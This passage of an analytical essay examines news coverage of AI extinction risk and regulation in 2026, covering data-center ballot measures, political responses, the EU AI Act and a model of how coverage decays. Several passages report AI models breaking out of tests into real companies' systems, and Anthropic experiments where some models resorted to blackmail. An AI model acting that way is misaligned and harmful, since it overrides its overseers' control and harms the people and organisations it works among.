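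These results came less than a week after Iowa radio station 1430 KASI's *Survey* (2026) reported that data centers were not a major priority for registered voters in five battleground states. Both can easily be true, because candidates compete for votes on every issue at once, while a ballot measure covers a single issue and even people who hardly care about it can vote on it.

An issue can change policy through a ballot measure without ranking high on the public agenda. Suppose that 1,000 people vote in a town with a measure on a proposed AI data center, and only 50 of them came because of it. If the town matches the country in Quinnipiac's poll, where 72% opposed an AI data center in their community and 21% supported one, about 720 voters will oppose the project and 210 will support it. The project will lose heavily even though 95% of the voters came for some other reason.

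The votes provide less evidence about the effect of news coverage. Measures get onto a ballot where opponents have already organized, so these towns aren't representative of the country. Voters could also learn about a proposed data center from planning notices, public meetings and angry neighbors. A researcher could compare towns that still have a local newspaper with similar towns that have lost theirs. If coverage matters, voters in towns with a newspaper should know more about the project, and they may vote differently.

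The same opinions pose a different risk to elected officials. Kiley and colleagues found that 61% of registered voters disliked officials who supported building data centers in their area, and 8% liked them for it. Among Republicans, 44% disliked such officials and 14% liked them. A county commissioner who reads those numbers has reason to vote against a project even if the local press never mentions it.

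A town can refuse a building permit, but it can't do much about the extinction risk from a model that a company trains in another state. People who worry about extinction mostly have to rely on national politicians, who are free to ignore an issue that few voters rank first.

### When do politicians follow the news?

Studies of whether the press influences politicians' agendas have produced conflicting results. Stefaan Walgrave and Peter Van Aelst tried to explain why in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (2006). They argued that the press's influence ranges from large to almost none, depending on the coverage, the political situation and what researchers count as a response.

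Politicians are more likely to react when many outlets cover the same issue in the same way, and when the issue is dramatic and outside most people's experience. Opposition parties have more use for bad news than governments do, because they can blame the government for it. The press tends to have less influence during election campaigns, because parties already have subjects they want to talk about.

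Walgrave and Van Aelst also separated symbolic responses, such as speeches and parliamentary questions, from substantial ones, such as laws and budgets. A politician can easily give a speech the day after a story breaks, but a law needs a draft, a majority and usually a good deal of money. Studies that count speeches should therefore find more media influence than studies that count laws, and a surge of coverage can easily lead politicians to talk about an issue a great deal without passing any legislation.

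Several of these conditions applied in September 2026. The story was dramatic, hardly anyone could judge it from experience, and most large outlets covered it. Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues later found that coverage influenced congressional hearings more during media storms than at other times, which would also make a response more likely. But the midterm campaign was under way, and both parties wanted to talk about prices. The theory would predict quick statements and few new laws.

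Government action also drives news coverage. State legislatures had passed more than a hundred AI laws by July without a wave of coverage about extinction, and governments themselves made much of the news in late September. A graph of coverage and official activity rising together that autumn couldn't establish which caused the other.

### Trump's task force

President Trump changed his public position several times. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. On October 4 he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On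 November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

Coverage may have pushed him toward a response, since he dismissed the danger on the day two networks led with it and created a task force while the subject was still in the news. But he had other reasons to act. AI models had broken into real companies' computer systems over the summer, which would concern intelligence agencies whether or not the public knew about it. The heads of leading AI companies had asked for a slowdown, and foreign leaders had issued a joint statement on controlling the most capable systems. Putting the intelligence director in charge suggests that the White House saw AI mainly as a security problem.

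Trump also had an electoral reason. The midterms were weeks away, and 67% of adults in the late-September AP-NORC poll disapproved of how he was handling AI. This reason is hard to separate from the effect of coverage, because the poll followed two weeks of alarming news. The executives also made their appeals during the wave of coverage and may have been partly reacting to it. If coverage affected the president, it could have done so mostly by changing what voters and executives said.

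Trump's policy may not have changed much. Ortutay and Sanders reported that he opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage, and he kept to that position in his November remarks. The change was mostly in his tone. In Walgrave and Van Aelst's terms, the task force looks like a fast symbolic response, though it could become a substantial one if it gets the power to inspect models or delay their release. The rejection of "robust" regulation after the election is equally consistent with Trump having responded to temporary pressure and with his never having changed his mind.

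### Burnham's compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham made his proposal on November 30, almost 12 weeks after Coxon's resignation. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office said Burnham wanted nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Burnham would also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

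The warning about self-improvement resembles what Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal*, so the September coverage may have influenced the speech. The coverage may also have made the speech safer to give, since a prime minister warning of losing control of AI would no longer sound eccentric.

Other explanations are at least as plausible. Britain needed proposals for its G20 presidency, and AI was an obvious choice because Britain had already hosted the international AI safety summit in 2023. The government also has an AI Security Institute, whose staff test advanced models and can brief ministers on what they find. A parliamentary committee had added pressure in September by calling for a dedicated AI bill.

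Burnham's reply to that demand is better evidence of the policy agenda than the speech is. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he indicated that international principles should come before a British bill. A reasonable argument for that order is that a British law wouldn't bind companies that train their models elsewhere. Putting principles first also lets the government respond to public alarm now and put off the harder decisions about what companies must do.

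The government's papers could show how much the coverage mattered. If officials were drafting the compact in August, the September wave of coverage can't have prompted it, although it might have moved the announcement forward or changed the language. If the first draft dates from late September, coverage becomes a much more likely cause, but officials could still have been reacting to the summer's break-ins or to other governments.

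## Why does attention to AI regulation fade between events?

A news story usually lasts for days, while a law takes years to draft, amend and enforce. Many of the decisions that determine what the law does come in months when nothing newsworthy seems to happen. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, for example, depends on negotiations in 2027, when the coverage of September 2026 will have faded, and any national laws based on it would take longer still.

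### The EU AI Act, step by step

The European Union's AI Act shows how far apart the two timetables can be. It regulates AI systems according to their risk, banning certain practices, setting requirements for high-risk systems and obliging companies to disclose some uses of AI. The last column of the table is a judgment about what each step offered a general newsroom and isn't based on article counts.

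| Step | Date | Appeal to a general newsroom |
|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | 2020 | Low: opinions but no decision |
| The European Commission proposes the law | April 2021 | Medium: an ambitious plan, years from taking effect |
| Parliament and governments amend it | 2021–2023 | Low at first, much higher after ChatGPT's release |
| Negotiators reach a deal | December 2023 | High: a deadline, a conflict and a result |
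| Parliament passes it | March 13, 2024 | Medium: a formal vote with a predictable result |
| It enters into force | August 1, 2024 | Low: few duties apply yet |
| Experts draft a code of practice | From late 2024 | Low: technical working groups |
| Full effect, under the original timetable | After August 2, 2026 | Low, unless a regulator punishes a famous company |

Most of the news appeal was in the middle of the lawmaking process, when the text was still open and companies and campaigners were fighting over it. The later steps matter at least as much to the people the law is meant to protect, because a ban has little effect until somebody enforces it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems, a proposal with large consequences that is hard to turn into a headline.

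Fear of extinction entered this process about halfway through. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* notes that Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the one-sentence extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the harms of automated systems, sees this as a success for an industry that wanted to shift attention away from proven harms. The sequence fits that account, but it fits equally well if officials were reacting to much more capable models.

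The concern then moved into the technical work. According to *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), the Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and prominent voice on existential risk, to chair one of the working groups on the code of practice in October 2024, 17 months after the extinction statement. Someone who followed only the headlines would have read the warning in May 2023 but could easily have missed the group whose work might affect how companies respond to it.

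### The Act in four Spanish newspapers

In *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act*, Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez (2026) studied how Spanish newspapers presented the law. They searched the websites of *El País*, *El Mundo*, *El Español* and *El Diario* for articles published between January 2020 and August 2024 that named the Act. They found 306 items, then removed duplicates, fragments and one-sentence news flashes. Even before filtering, each newspaper averaged fewer than one and a half articles a month, over a period that includes the Act's proposal, the political agreement and the final vote.

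The study doesn't count articles by month, so it can't establish when coverage peaked, but two details hint that it was around the final negotiations. Five of the study's eight dated examples come from that period, between May 2023 and January 2024. However, the researchers chose these examples to illustrate lobbying and activism, which are easiest to find while a law's text can still change. In addition, 176 passages presented the Act as a historic agreement that made the EU a leading regulator, a theme that fits the December deal better than any other step.

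Risk was the most common theme, in 488 passages, followed by the Act's legal implications (473) and human rights (450), while benefits appeared in 247. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, so an article could hardly summarize it without using the word, which weakens the researchers' conclusion that the newspapers put risk first. The kinds of risk are more informative. Privacy came up in 277 passages, bias in 199, disinformation in 159 and jobs in 135, but existential or philosophical risk in only 32. Von der Leyen had repeated the extinction warning, but these newspapers seldom connected it with the law.

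Corporate lobbying appeared in 79 passages and digital rights activism in 62. Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez describe this coverage as favoring the lobbyists' perspective. Their evidence doesn't show this, because a passage about lobbying may well be critical of it. They themselves found that articles tended to link lobbying with AI's risks and with obstacles to the law. The differences between newspapers are more striking. *El Diario* quoted several digital rights groups directly, whereas *El Español* mentioned none of them.

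The researchers also coded 3,334 passages for tone. Critical (1,094) and positive (1,056) passages were almost equally common, but only 49, about 1.5%, were educational or explanatory. The researchers reached 100% agreement only after several rounds of discussion, so that figure doesn't show that other coders would agree. Even so, they probably didn't miscode enough passages to change the finding that explanation was rare.

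This shortage of explanation may be one reason attention fades. Readers who never learned what a "high-risk system" is have little reason to open an article about postponing the rules for such systems, and a reporter writing that article has to explain the whole law again. The researchers also found little coverage of "digital sovereignty", roughly the EU's control over its own data and technology, which appeared in just 40 passages despite being a central aim of EU policy. They suggest that journalists didn't fully understand the idea and preferred subjects with an immediate impact.

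### A simple model of decay

The fading of a news story can be described roughly with one equation:

A(t) = b + P × 2^(−t/h)

A(t) is the number of articles a week, t weeks after the peak. The normal level of coverage is b, the extra coverage at the peak is P, and h is the half-life, the time the extra coverage takes to halve. Suppose a subject normally gets 100 articles a week, and an event adds 400 at the peak. With a half-life of one week, the extra coverage falls to 200, 100, 50 and then 25 articles a week over the next four weeks. Few readers could tell the resulting total of 125 from the normal 100.

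| Weeks after the peak | Extra articles if h is one week | Extra articles if h is two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 200 | 283 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 |
| 8 | 2 | 25 |

Attention lasts only slightly longer after a bigger event. Doubling the peak from 400 extra articles to 800 would add just one half-life, or one week, to the time coverage takes to fall to any given level. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and Parliament voted on it about 14 weeks later. With a half-life of one week, even a peak of 800 extra articles at the time of the agreement would have fallen to less than one by the vote.

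The normal level of coverage, b, matters much more over a year than the size of a peak. A peak of 400 extra articles in a week, halving each week after that, adds about 800 articles in all. Raising b by 16 articles a week adds 832 in a year, and it also means someone is covering the subject when a committee quietly changes a bill.

The model's main weakness is that it allows for only one event. In Couaran and colleagues' data, risk and safety coverage was almost as high in January 2024 as in October 2023. A half-life of a week or two can't produce that unless something new happened in between. The one-week half-life is also an assumption, and it may be too long for an ordinary story. In the experiment by King and colleagues, the extra Twitter discussion had almost disappeared by the sixth day. Attention to a resignation that leads to statements by senators, executives and a president will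 probably last longer.

### Coverage after September 2026

The September coverage would be a good test of the model, but the main counts end too early to show how quickly the surge faded or whether it left the normal level of coverage higher. Couaran and colleagues' series ends in June, and CARMA's third-quarter report, which Doglu describes, ends with September. CARMA's samples grew from about 1,000 articles a month in the first half of the year to about 1,160 a month in the third quarter, but this rise may reflect how many articles CARMA chose to analyze rather than how many the outlets published.

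News outlets continued to cover the risk of human extinction from AI. On October 9 *Fortune* published a commentary by Serazio (2026), *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, which argued that extinction warnings can advertise the technology's power. Almost three weeks later, IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* (2026) reported that Nate Soares, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 50%, had stopped saving for retirement. On November 10 *WIRED* ran an article headlined "The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot" (listed in the AI Now Institute's *Press Archives*).

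These examples fit the model's prediction that some extra coverage remains in the weeks after a peak, but they fit a permanently higher level of coverage equally well. They also suggest a change in the kind of story, since a commentary on motives and a profile of one man's savings don't depend on a new event. Newsrooms often publish such pieces once the original news is over.

Past surges in coverage of AI extinction risk give some reason to expect attention to fade. In October 2025, the Fox News media critic Kurtz (2025) asked in *Apocalypse Now?* why the media were "suddenly freaking out" about AI, after the *New York Times* ran an essay on how it might end the world. Five months later, a podcast episode from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy was titled *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Its introduction dated the height of the fear to "a few years ago"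 and said people had moved on to using AI for work, school and birthday parties. In mid-September 2026, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described another surge in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. All three accounts are impressions, and Hendrycks's organization campaigns on extinction risk, but together they describe alarm that repeatedly returns and then fades.

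The normal level of attention has probably risen over a longer period. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) measured the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk each year. The share was low before 2016, and AI risk has been a persistent topic since. However, a yearly share can't show whether the normal level rose or peaks became more frequent, and a business newspaper's coverage of AI risk will include many risks that matter mainly to investors.

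Coverage of regulation needs to be counted separately from coverage of AI risk, because the September surge could easily have led to a lasting increase in stories about frightening AI systems but not in stories about the bills meant to control them. A researcher could check by running the same search for AI legislation in several quiet weeks before the resignation and several in early 2027.

### The comparison with climate change

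Climate change is the usual example of a slow, technical danger that the press covered badly. Hashim applies the lesson to AI in *The media reckons with AGI*, a prediction for 2025 on Nieman Lab, a website about the future of journalism. In 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that man-made climate change was real and potentially catastrophic. In Hashim's account, journalists then spent decades presenting two sides instead of the scientific consensus, so the public and politicians took the problem much less seriously than they should have. Hashim fears that newsrooms are repeating the mistake by dismissing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of mental tasks, as a marketing stunt.

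The best-known evidence for the complaint about climate coverage is *Balance as Bias*, a 2004 study of leading American newspapers by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff. They found that much of the coverage gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to global warming and the view that natural variation could explain it. This was false balance, because climate scientists largely agreed on the first view.

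There is no comparable agreement about whether AI could cause human extinction. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. According to a summary by Human-IST, a research institute at the University of Fribourg, they concluded that whether AI could escape human control remains "highly contested" and that the literature contains many bold claims with little support. But the review covered only papers in two academic databases, while a lot of research on AI safety appears as preprints and company reports. The journal also accepted it in November 2025, before AI models broke out of tests and into real companies' systems, though those break-ins didn't create a consensus about extinction either.

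An article that reports disagreement about the chance of extinction is accurate if it conveys who disagrees and about what. The charge of false balance is much stronger for other claims about AI. For example, criminals use cloned voices to commit fraud, and a reporter who gave equal time to someone denying it would make the mistake the Boykoffs described.

Hashim could reply that reporters in 1988 had no settled consensus either. The United Nations set up its climate panel only that year, and if newsrooms had waited for its first assessment before taking Hansen seriously, they would have lost valuable time. This is the best version of the analogy because it concerns how to treat a serious warning before experts agree.

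The comparison with Hansen's testimony still has two problems. First, Hansen could point to temperature records and well-understood physics, while nobody can measure how close the world is to losing control of AI. Second, people remember his testimony because he was right. Few people draw analogies to warnings that proved wrong, so one famous success is weak evidence of how often such warnings are correct.

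The oil and AI industries also have different interests. Oil companies had an obvious reason to deny that their product was dangerous, whereas some of the loudest warnings about AI come from people who build it. Those warnings may be sincere, or they may be advertising, as Serazio suggests, or both. Reporters who learned from climate coverage to distrust an industry's reassurances get little guidance from it on how to treat an industry's warnings.

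Climate coverage is also a less encouraging example than Hashim implies. Hashim says newsrooms have begun to cover the crisis properly in recent years, but Americans were no more concerned in 2026 than in 2020. According to Jones (2026), in *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, 44% of American adults worried "a great deal" about climate change in 2026, close to the high of 46% in 2020. Party loyalty, a pandemic and inflation may have held concern down, and it might have fallen without the improved coverage. Still, the poll gives some reason to doubt that better reporting on AI would steadily increase public pressure.

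Hashim's advice is easier to defend than the historical parallel. He asks newsrooms to expand AI coverage, examine what a world with AGI could look like, and scrutinize whether governments are doing enough about the risks. Newsrooms can do this without a consensus on extinction risk. Hashim has a stake in more coverage because he works for Tarbell, which funds AI reporting, but more coverage would address the part of the decay model that matters most over time.

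### What brings attention back

Scheduled events are the most dependable way to revive coverage of a slow-moving subject, because editors can plan for them. A summit gives them a date, famous people and a declaration to judge. Before COP31, the United Nations climate conference of late 2026, governments were considering a pledge on AI, and a critic from the AI Now Institute objected that it had no concrete climate targets. The objection appeared in Politico Pro, a subscription service for people who work on policy. Detailed coverage of regulation may continue between events, but it often appears in specialist publications that most voters never see.

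Coverage of summits fades afterward, as it does with other events. Climate coverage, for example, rose sharply around the 2009 Copenhagen conference and then fell. A regular report, such as an annual count of AI incidents or a regulator's list of penalties, is usually a smaller story, but it gives reporters a reason to write each year about what has changed. Editors soon learn to ignore such a report if it reaches the same conclusion every time.

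Elections made AI regulation news in November 2026. Within about a week of the midterms, journalists had asked AI Now Institute staff about the votes on data centers, a data company's hiring of a former senator as a new Congress prepared to scrutinize the company, and OpenAI's attempts to shape the 2028 election. These examples come from the institute's list of coverage that mentions it, which shows what kinds of event attracted reporters but not how much they wrote. During elections, AI also faces strong competition for attention from prices, healthcare and war, and after the vote, the candidates who were talking about AI have less reason to continue.

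Court cases suit the press better than most legislation. A lawsuit has named opponents and an uncertain outcome, and it can force a company to hand over documents that reporters could not otherwise get. In January 2024, a month after the deal on the AI Act, *El País* published an article about an activist fighting AI in the courts, under a headline calling it "the fight of our lives". But a case can run for years with long gaps between hearings, and a settlement may end it before the most interesting evidence becomes public.

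Local disputes may be the strongest source of renewed attention because they happen at different times. If each fight over a data center adds 40 articles in its peak week and coverage then halves every week, a new fight somewhere each week would soon keep national coverage close to 80 extra articles a week (40 + 20 + 10 and so on). Ten such fights would produce 800 articles in total, the same as a single event that peaks at 400, but would spread them over months. This would keep the subject in the news even though coverage of each fight fades just as fast.

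Data centers have roughly followed this course. Fortune (2026) reports that when two senior researchers left OpenAI in May 2024, pollsters barely tracked opposition to data centers, and much of the public saw the company's troubles as an internal drama. By early 2026, opinion on data centers had moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition. But these disputes don't renew interest in every kind of AI regulation, because a newspaper covering a town's argument about water and electricity has no particular reason to explain audits of frontier models.

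Films can revive an issue without any event. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which looks for ways to mobilize the public on AI risk, credits the 1983 film *The Day After* with drawing public attention to nuclear war and the 2006 documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* with doing the same for climate change. The paper's examples are all successes, and including films that few people watched would make the method look less promising.

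Unlike the other approaches, dedicated beats and follow-up reporting raise the normal level of coverage instead of adding another peak. A reporter assigned to AI policy has to file stories in quiet weeks too, and already knows what a high-risk system is, so an article about a postponed rule takes a day instead of a week. Many of these stories will attract few readers, however, and an editor who judges the beat by clicks will be tempted to move the reporter to a more popular topic a few months before the enforcement dates.

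## What do journalists and commentators owe the public on AI regulation?

No American law requires a newspaper to keep a reporter on AI policy when there is little news about it. In 1974 the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that had forced newspapers to print replies from candidates they criticized. The court wrote that press responsibility, "like many other virtues", cannot be legislated. Any duty to the public is therefore a matter of professional ethics, and journalists disagree about what that duty is. The debate over AI coverage is mostly among four positions.

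### Returning to unresolved risks

One view is that the press should keep covering serious unresolved risks, even when there is no fresh news. It draws on the Hutchins Commission, a group made up mostly of American academics, which published *A Free and Responsible Press* in 1947 with money from Henry Luce, the publisher of *Time*. The commission argued that because the press has so much influence over what citizens know, it owes them a truthful and comprehensive account of events "in a context which gives them meaning". Scholars later called this social responsibility theory. It goes further than the older watchdog role, in which journalists expose abuses by powerful people, because it also applies to dangers that nobody has caused yet.

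Hashim gives the best case for applying this standard to AI. In his account, almost everyone who took imminent AGI seriously at the end of 2024 worked at an AI company, and without regulation those companies could make decisions for all of humanity. People can't object to decisions they haven't heard about. Attention also lapses for reasons unrelated to the danger. When the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy asked in March 2026 why people had stopped talking about the AI apocalypse, nobody had shown that the earlier warnings were wrong.

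John Mecklin, who edits the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, says the magazine covers "the most important things first and most strongly", because without a civilization the other issues won't matter. Applied strictly, that rule would put even a tiny chance of extinction ahead of any certain harm, so an editor also has to judge how likely each catastrophe is. In 2020 the *Bulletin* devoted about 40% of its focus to nuclear weapons and another 40% to climate change. AI belonged to a third group, made up of technologies that could make those two threats worse. Mecklin told the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) in 2023 that experts differed significantly on whether superintelligence would ever exist.

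Walter Lippmann doubted that the press could keep steady watch over public affairs. In *Public Opinion* (1922), he compared it to a searchlight that moves restlessly from one episode to the next, and argued that society needs permanent institutions to do the steady watching. A regulator or a public testing institute could do that for AI, but voters would still need journalists to tell them if the regulator had no staff.

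### Leaving priorities to the public

Other journalists think their job is to report what happens and let the public decide what matters. Nobody elected them, and a voter who has heard about AI and still ranks grocery prices first may understand her own interests better than an editor does. Restraint can also protect trust, because readers who suspect a newspaper of campaigning for AI laws may stop believing its factual reports about AI.

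Editors influence the public's priorities whether they want to or not, because they have to put some story at the top of the page. If they defer to officials, they let whoever is speaking in the legislature that week choose the story.

Presenting both sides doesn't solve the problem either. Improve the News' *Open Letter Calls for Superintelligence Development Ban* puts an "establishment-critical narrative" about the danger next to a "pro-establishment narrative". Readers can learn from labels like these that there are two narratives, but not how many researchers believe each one or why.

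In the *Irish Times* column *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) complained that coverage of the debate leaves people "uncomfortably short on answers". Although reporters can't settle a question that divides experts, they can answer smaller ones, such as what an AI model did when it escaped a test, or what a bill would make companies do. People who have those answers are much better able to set their own priorities.

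### Putting documented harms first

Several critics of the September coverage, including Lennard, wanted more attention to the harm AI is already doing. The trainer Olaya Argüeso Pérez takes a strict version of this position, quoted on a guidance card in Journalism AI Library's *Reporting on AI*: "Avoid describing AI to your audience as an existential threat." Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) contrasts forecasts of extinction with the more than 1,600 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Shendruk's examples include a self-driving Waymo car that struck a child in California, and scammers who used deepfakes of the Canadian prime minister to cheat an 86-year-old woman out of nearly $1 million.

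A reporter covering events like these can make the story about regulation by asking which rule would have protected the victims.

Taken strictly, however, Argüeso Pérez's rule would stop journalists from covering prevention. Governments regulate nuclear plants and new medicines before anyone gets hurt, and a reporter who waited for victims would miss those decisions. The rule also makes the journalist settle a disputed question, because never mentioning a danger implies that it is negligible.

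### Testing what companies claim

The fourth position is that a journalist's first duty is to find out whether what AI companies say is true. Sayash Kapoor, Hilke Schellmann and Ari Sen wrote a guide for CJR along these lines. Princeton CITP's *CITP Researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI* summarizes the guide's advice that reporters should resist hype, question the data and look into companies' labor practices. AI researcher Abeba Birhane told the three that reporters "tend to just pick whatever the author or the model producer has said".

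Journalists need to check alarming claims as carefully as flattering ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. *Sincerity Wins The War* (Where's Your Ed At) attacks Axios for printing this without asking what data it was based on. Jones (2026) makes the same complaint about September's extinction estimates in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, a post for the campaign group Pull the Plug, saying journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence".

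Both writers then go further than their evidence. Where's Your Ed At calls Amodei's forecast a "fib", but the absence of published data shows only that nobody else can check it. Jones cites failed predictions about spam and Mars, which came from other people and are weak evidence about AI. A reporter who assumes that a company is lying has not checked its claims, and neither has one who copies out its press release. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, gives an example of untested skepticism: a *New Yorker* essay that criticized ChatGPT's effects on its users, though its author admitted never having used it.

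This position also lets the companies choose what gets covered. A newsroom that only checked their statements would miss a committee amendment that none of them mentioned.

### Where the positions conflict

The four duties are compatible in many stories. A reporter covering the Hugging Face incident could describe an actual break-in, test OpenAI's account of it, explain what it suggests about loss of control, and leave readers to decide how much it should affect their vote. Outlets can also divide the work, with the *Bulletin* returning to catastrophic risks every month while a local newspaper follows the dispute over a data center.

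Journalists and commentators should not sacrifice verification to meet their other duties, because an unchecked story about a present harm is no more useful to readers than an unchecked forecast.

The conflict matters when time or space is short. An editor with one free reporter can have her interview fraud victims or read a company's long risk report, but not both by Friday. Mecklin and Argüeso Pérez also disagree directly about language. Mecklin treats existential risks as a category of news, while Argüeso Pérez tells journalists to avoid the term. A reasonable compromise is to use it when the story is about that risk, say who is making the claim, and leave it out of stories about homework or electricity bills.

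### Reporters, editors and columnists

Reporters owe the public an accurate account of what happened and of the evidence for it. Editors are responsible for much of what reporters don't control, including the headline, where the story appears, whether it is labelled opinion, and whether to follow it up. The Editors' Code of Practice, which most large British newspapers have agreed to follow, treats a headline that the article doesn't support as an inaccuracy.

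A news summary can present an opinion piece as reporting. On October 3, 2026, *TIME* ran an opinion essay by Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. About an hour later, the site Newsroom America published a summary, *Media Monitor* (2026). The summary kept Irving's caveat that he wasn't claiming precision, and its headline correctly called the piece an essay. But its text began "TIME is reporting", even though *TIME* had published the estimate as one man's opinion and had not reported it as a finding.

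Columnists have more freedom than reporters. The British code lets newspapers campaign as long as they distinguish comment from fact, so a columnist may argue repeatedly for AI licensing. Columnists can also return to an unresolved risk more easily, because they don't need a new event to write about. CJR describes how Casey Newton, Joshua Rothman of *The New Yorker* and other writers urged fellow journalists to take AGI seriously, and interviews the critic Max Read for a more detached view.

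This freedom doesn't extend to misrepresenting opponents. One practical test is whether opponents would recognize their own position in the account given of it. The blogger Scott Alexander mostly passes this test in an October exchange with the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that AI is so dangerous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) links to Pinker's letter, reports that Pinker denies making personal attacks, and agrees with him that live debates are a bad way to find the truth. Alexander also calls Pinker's writing on AI "dishonorable", which is harsh, but readers can follow the link and decide whether Pinker deserves it.

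Columnists should also disclose what they or their employers stand to gain. The *New York Times*, for example, is suing OpenAI, and its publisher has complained that the profession is "too passive" about AI companies' abuses, as Reuters Institute's *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger* reports. A *Times* columnist who wants stricter AI laws could disclose the paper's interest in one sentence.

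### Explaining a probability

No field has a track record of predicting extinction from AI, and Shendruk calls a percentage estimate of that risk "a hunch with a percent sign". Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that when most people, including journalists, hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic, they assume it is an expert estimate.

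A reporter who quotes a probability in a story about AI risk can say who gave the number, what event it refers to, by when, and how the person arrived at it. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, advises editors to explain whether a probability is someone's judgment or comes from a specified model. Reporters can also ask what observation would make the forecaster change the number.

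Journalists can easily lose the time limit when they repeat an estimate of AI risk. Hubinger's estimate covered the next decade, to about 2036. Shendruk's column, which is about the misuse of such numbers, restates it as the chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". The column also lists famous people's estimates in a table without time limits, so readers can't tell whether Amodei's 10–25% is more or less alarming than Hubinger's figure.

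The period a forecast covers can change how it compares with another. Shendruk describes a 2022 forecasting exercise with 169 participants, in which the most pessimistic group, specialists in existential risk, gave a median chance of 4.75% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. That is about half of Hubinger's estimate, but it covers 78 years. Spread evenly, it comes to only about 0.6% a decade, so Hubinger's figure is at least 16 times as high for the same length of time. The even spread is a simplification, since people who fear superintelligence tend to expect most of the danger around the time someone first builds it.

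These numbers can be informative even though they are judgments rather than measurements, so Shendruk goes too far in concluding that they are meaningless. If Hubinger had said "one in a million", readers would have learned that he wasn't worried. A reporter can present the figure as a sign of how worried an informed person is, without suggesting that anyone calculated it.

Experiments cited as evidence need the same care. Davila Montenegro gives the example of Anthropic's 2025 tests of 16 models, some of which resorted to blackmail in a simulated company. The researchers had deliberately restricted the harmless options. The tests exposed a dangerous behavior, but they didn't measure how often it would occur in ordinary use, and no one can derive a probability of extinction from them.

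### Rewriting a headline

Suppose a safety researcher at an AI company writes online, "My guess is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years", and adds that today's models pose little risk. A news site runs the story under this invented headline:

> AI firm confirms 10% chance of human extinction by 2036

A more accurate version would be:

> Safety researcher at AI firm guesses 10% chance AI kills everyone within ten years

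| Original | Rewrite | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "AI firm" | "Safety researcher at AI firm" | One employee gave the estimate, and the company took no position. |
| "confirms" | "guesses" | Confirming something means establishing that it is true. "Guess" was the researcher's own word, and "puts" would suit someone who hadn't used it. |
| "human extinction" | "AI kills everyone" | The original doesn't name the cause, so the figure could include nuclear war. The new wording is blunt because the researcher was. |
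| "by 2036" | "within ten years" | The period is the same, but a calendar year looks like a deadline. |

The new headline is four words longer. The remark about today's models belongs in the line underneath, where most people who see the headline will see it.

Real headlines and summaries have had similar faults. The subheading of The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) presented Hubinger's personal estimate as "Anthropic's admission" of the risk. The article also said Hubinger had "confirmed" Coxon's claim. That wording is easier to defend, because an employee can confirm that colleagues hold a belief. The headline of Scribner's Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) included "if the worst fears come true", but the summary referred to "Anthropic's warning".

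Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* attributed the number to a researcher. But its wording combines a probability with "could", and a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone is a weaker claim than a 10% chance that it will.

A headline can include the word "could" and still exaggerate. Freethink quotes one from the ChatGPT era that said humans could go extinct "When Evil Superhuman AI Robots Rise Up Like the Terminator". The word "when" implies that the uprising is certain, and the description of the robots is borrowed from a film.

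### Reporting a real disagreement

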